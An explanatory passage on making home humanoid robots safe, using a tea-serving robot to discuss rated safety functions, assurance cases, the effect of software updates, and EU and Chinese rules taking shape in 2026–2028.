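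A neural network can't get a rating in the same way, because it can fail without any component breaking. A person detector that misses a child under a blanket is working as trained. It will probably miss the child again whenever the scene recurs, and a second copy of the network would miss the child too.

| Rule | What a rated function can cover | What still depends on a learned component |
|---|---|---|
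| 1. Contact below injury limits | Caps on joint speed and torque | Recognising a head or a child, which need lower limits |
| 2. Slow near people | Slowing for anything a safety-rated laser scanner detects | Telling a person from a chair, and seeing people outside the scanner's beam |
| 3. No hot liquid above a person | Caps on acceleration and on the tilt of the hand | Recognising that the liquid is hot and who is beneath it |
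| 4. No touching without consent | A switch that the adult holds down during the touch | Understanding a spoken or gestured "yes" or "no" |
| 5. Stop when told | The signal from a stop button | Understanding speech, and balancing after the stop |

Rule 1 fits this approach best, but the function would have to limit the hand's total speed, not just the speed of the arm joints, because the legs also carry the hand forward. Rule 2 fits less well in a home than in a factory. A scanner that cannot tell people from furniture would slow the robot beside every chair, and it might scan at ankle height while the robot's elbow passes the adult's face.

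The switch for rule 4 is based on the enabling device used in factories. An operator working close to a robot holds the device, and the robot stops when the operator lets go. The switch gives the adult a reliable way to withdraw consent without speaking. It would not suit someone with a weak grip, and holding it does not show that the person understands what the robot is about to do.

The method depends on separating the limiter from the learned controller, and that separation is also weaker in a humanoid. When the limiter brakes the arm, the learned whole-body controller has to keep the robot upright, so even a fully rated circuit can trigger a fall.

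### An assurance case for the tea

The parts that no rated function covers need other evidence. An assurance case combines all the evidence in a structured argument that the robot is safe enough for a stated use. For the tea, it could start with this claim:

*While serving hot drinks under the stated conditions, the robot injures someone in fewer than one in a million approaches and scalds someone in fewer than one in 100 million.*

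At 200 approaches a day, the first figure allows one injury per household about every 14 years. A family might accept that for a bruise but not for a scald, so the second figure is stricter. Demonstrating it directly would take 300 million approaches without a scald, which no realistic trial could provide, so the evidence has to come from independent protections. If the robot tips the mug over someone less than once in a million approaches, and the lid fails in fewer than one tip out of 100, the combined rate is below one in 100 million.

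The operating conditions limit what the evidence has to cover. They might include a level, dry floor, good lighting, a lidded mug, a seated adult who is awake, no more than one child in the room and a battery with at least 30% charge. If any condition is no longer met, the robot has to put the mug down and stop serving.

The robot also has to detect when a condition stops holding, which can mean relying on learned perception again. Sometimes a simple device can detect the change instead. For example, a switch on a stair gate could let the robot carry tea only while the gate is closed. Engineers can give that circuit a safety rating, although an adult still has to confirm which side of the gate the child is on.

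| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Changes that reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm's impacts stay below the limits | Force measurements at the capped speed, and the limiter's rating | Nobody has force limits for young children | New arm, hand, padding or speed cap |
| The robot slows in time | Missed detections and delays, measured for different people, clothes and poses | People in poses that the tests left out | New camera or perception network |
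| Hot tea stays 0.4 metres from the child | Staged crossings that record the distance throughout, and spill tests with the lid | Children may move in ways nobody staged | New policy, planner, prompt or mug |
| The robot touches only with consent | Trials with refusal, silence, withdrawal and a television on | A "yes" may answer another question | New speech model or planner |
| The robot stops and stays upright | Stops triggered throughout the walking cycle, with a full mug and on a rug | The balancing policy has no rated failure probability | New whole-body controller, load or floor |

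Two of these doubts, the missing force limits for children and the unrated balance, seem too serious for an unrestricted release. A manufacturer could restrict the first release so that the robot serves tea only when no child is in the room, and leaves the mug on a side table and backs away before the adult reaches for it. Supervised deliveries under those conditions could provide evidence about walking, stopping and spills before the manufacturer allows handovers, but almost none about children.

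Assurance cases can also fail because their writers assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that those who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying, and so missed serious design flaws. People could easily make the same mistake about a robot with a long record free of accidents. An assessor who did not build the robot should look for ways the safety claim could be false, and should have the authority to delay the release.

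A lawsuit against Figure raises the question of who has the authority to decide whether a robot may work near people. CNBC reported in November 2025 that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, had sued the company in federal court in California. Gruendel alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies the allegations and told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. The complaint alone does not establish that the robots are dangerous or that the dismissal was retaliation.

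### What a software update invalidates

An update can remove the basis for a release without any visible change. According to 凤凰网, Gemini Robotics 2.5 completes tasks 20 to 30% faster than an earlier baseline. Suppose a similar update makes the tea robot's hand 25% faster. Peak force rises in proportion to speed, so the hand's peak force on a trapped chest would rise from 140 N at 0.28 m/s to 175 N at 0.35 m/s.

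If a rated limiter caps the hand at 0.28 m/s, a controller update can't make the hand move faster than that, and the old force measurements remain valid. Engineers have to measure again if only training kept the robot to that speed. Keeping safety functions separate from the learned controller therefore saves work at every update, as long as the update can't change them.

Evidence about the policy's own behaviour does not carry over so easily to a new version. A new policy may spill less tea on average but come closer to children who approach from the left. Engineers can run the old and new versions through the same staged scenes and look for any in which the new one does worse. This catches known dangers with little effort, but it does not replace a count of 3 million clean approaches, which has to start again after each update. With monthly updates, 500 robots would each have to make 200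 approaches a day to finish the count before the next update, and they would be testing the new policy on the people they approached.

A cautious manufacturer would therefore first install an update in a few homes where the robots are supervised, compare the number of near misses with the previous version's, and keep that version ready to restore. The same applies to adding a sentence to the planner's prompt, which can change the route the robot takes with a hot mug even though it changes no network weights.

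### European rules from January 2027

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. The draft ISO standard for balancing robots will not cover homes, so general product law matters more there.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The original text gave the date as 14 January, but it was later corrected, according to the machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions. A manufacturer of a home humanoid first has to check whether the regulation applies, because it excludes some household appliances that come under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment. The EU has treated ISO 13482 as a machinery standard, which suggests that a robot servant counts as machinery.

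Annex I of the regulation lists products that need stricter assessment. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". These components are in Part A, so an outside body must always assess them. A learned person detector that slows the robot under rule 2 could be one of these components. Manufacturers may dispute this if the network learns only before sale, because a network with fixed weights does not obviously "evolve".

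According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendment, which requires them to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

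The new requirements will apply only to high-risk AI. Northern Ireland also applies the Machinery Regulation, and the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) sets out two conditions for AI to count as high-risk. The AI must serve a safety purpose or be able to endanger people if it fails, and the machine must belong to a category that normally requires outside assessment, including categories where a manufacturer can avoid the assessment by following recognised standards. AI that only improves convenience or performance does not count. The UK government expects relatively few machines to qualify at present.

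Under these conditions, the tea robot may not need outside assessment if its manufacturer builds every safety function from conventional circuits, even though a trained policy decides where the hot mug goes. The law would then encourage manufacturers to keep safety functions separate from the trained policy, which makes a robot easier to verify, but it would leave them to judge whether the policy satisfies rules 3 and 4.

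Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the amendment for temporarily leaving machinery without equivalent AI-specific obligations. The gap could last about 18 months after the regulation starts to apply. EUROGIP stresses that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full, so manufacturers still cannot sell unsafe robots during the delay. But regulators would have fewer specific duties to enforce, for example on training data or on monitoring AI systems after sale.

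The regulation also defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new protective measures. A company that installs its own policy on another firm's humanoid could therefore take on the manufacturer's legal duties. Updates that the original manufacturer planned are not substantial modifications, but the robot must still comply after them. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* advises manufacturers to consider how AI updates affect compliance and to start building a safety case now. Intertek sells testing services, but its advice makes sense because updates undermine evidence gathered before them.

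### China's planned safety standards

China is taking a more specific approach, with mandatory standards for humanoids. 周 and 张 report that the industry ministry's December proposals include one standard on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety, in addition to the ethics standard.

The ministry is still consulting on whether to start these projects, so manufacturers do not yet have force limits, fall tests or battery requirements to follow. Once a mandatory national standard takes effect, companies are not allowed to sell products in China that fail to meet it. If its drafters can find the data, a mechanical standard could therefore settle questions that the tea robot's assurance case leaves open, such as how hard a humanoid may touch a child.

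The two standards are part of a much larger programme. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a draft guideline from the same ministry calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading what the robots can do. Deployment is moving faster than this standards work. In June 2026, the ministry and China's state assets regulator launched an initiative to put humanoids into regular use in selected settings by the end of the year and to build the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units.
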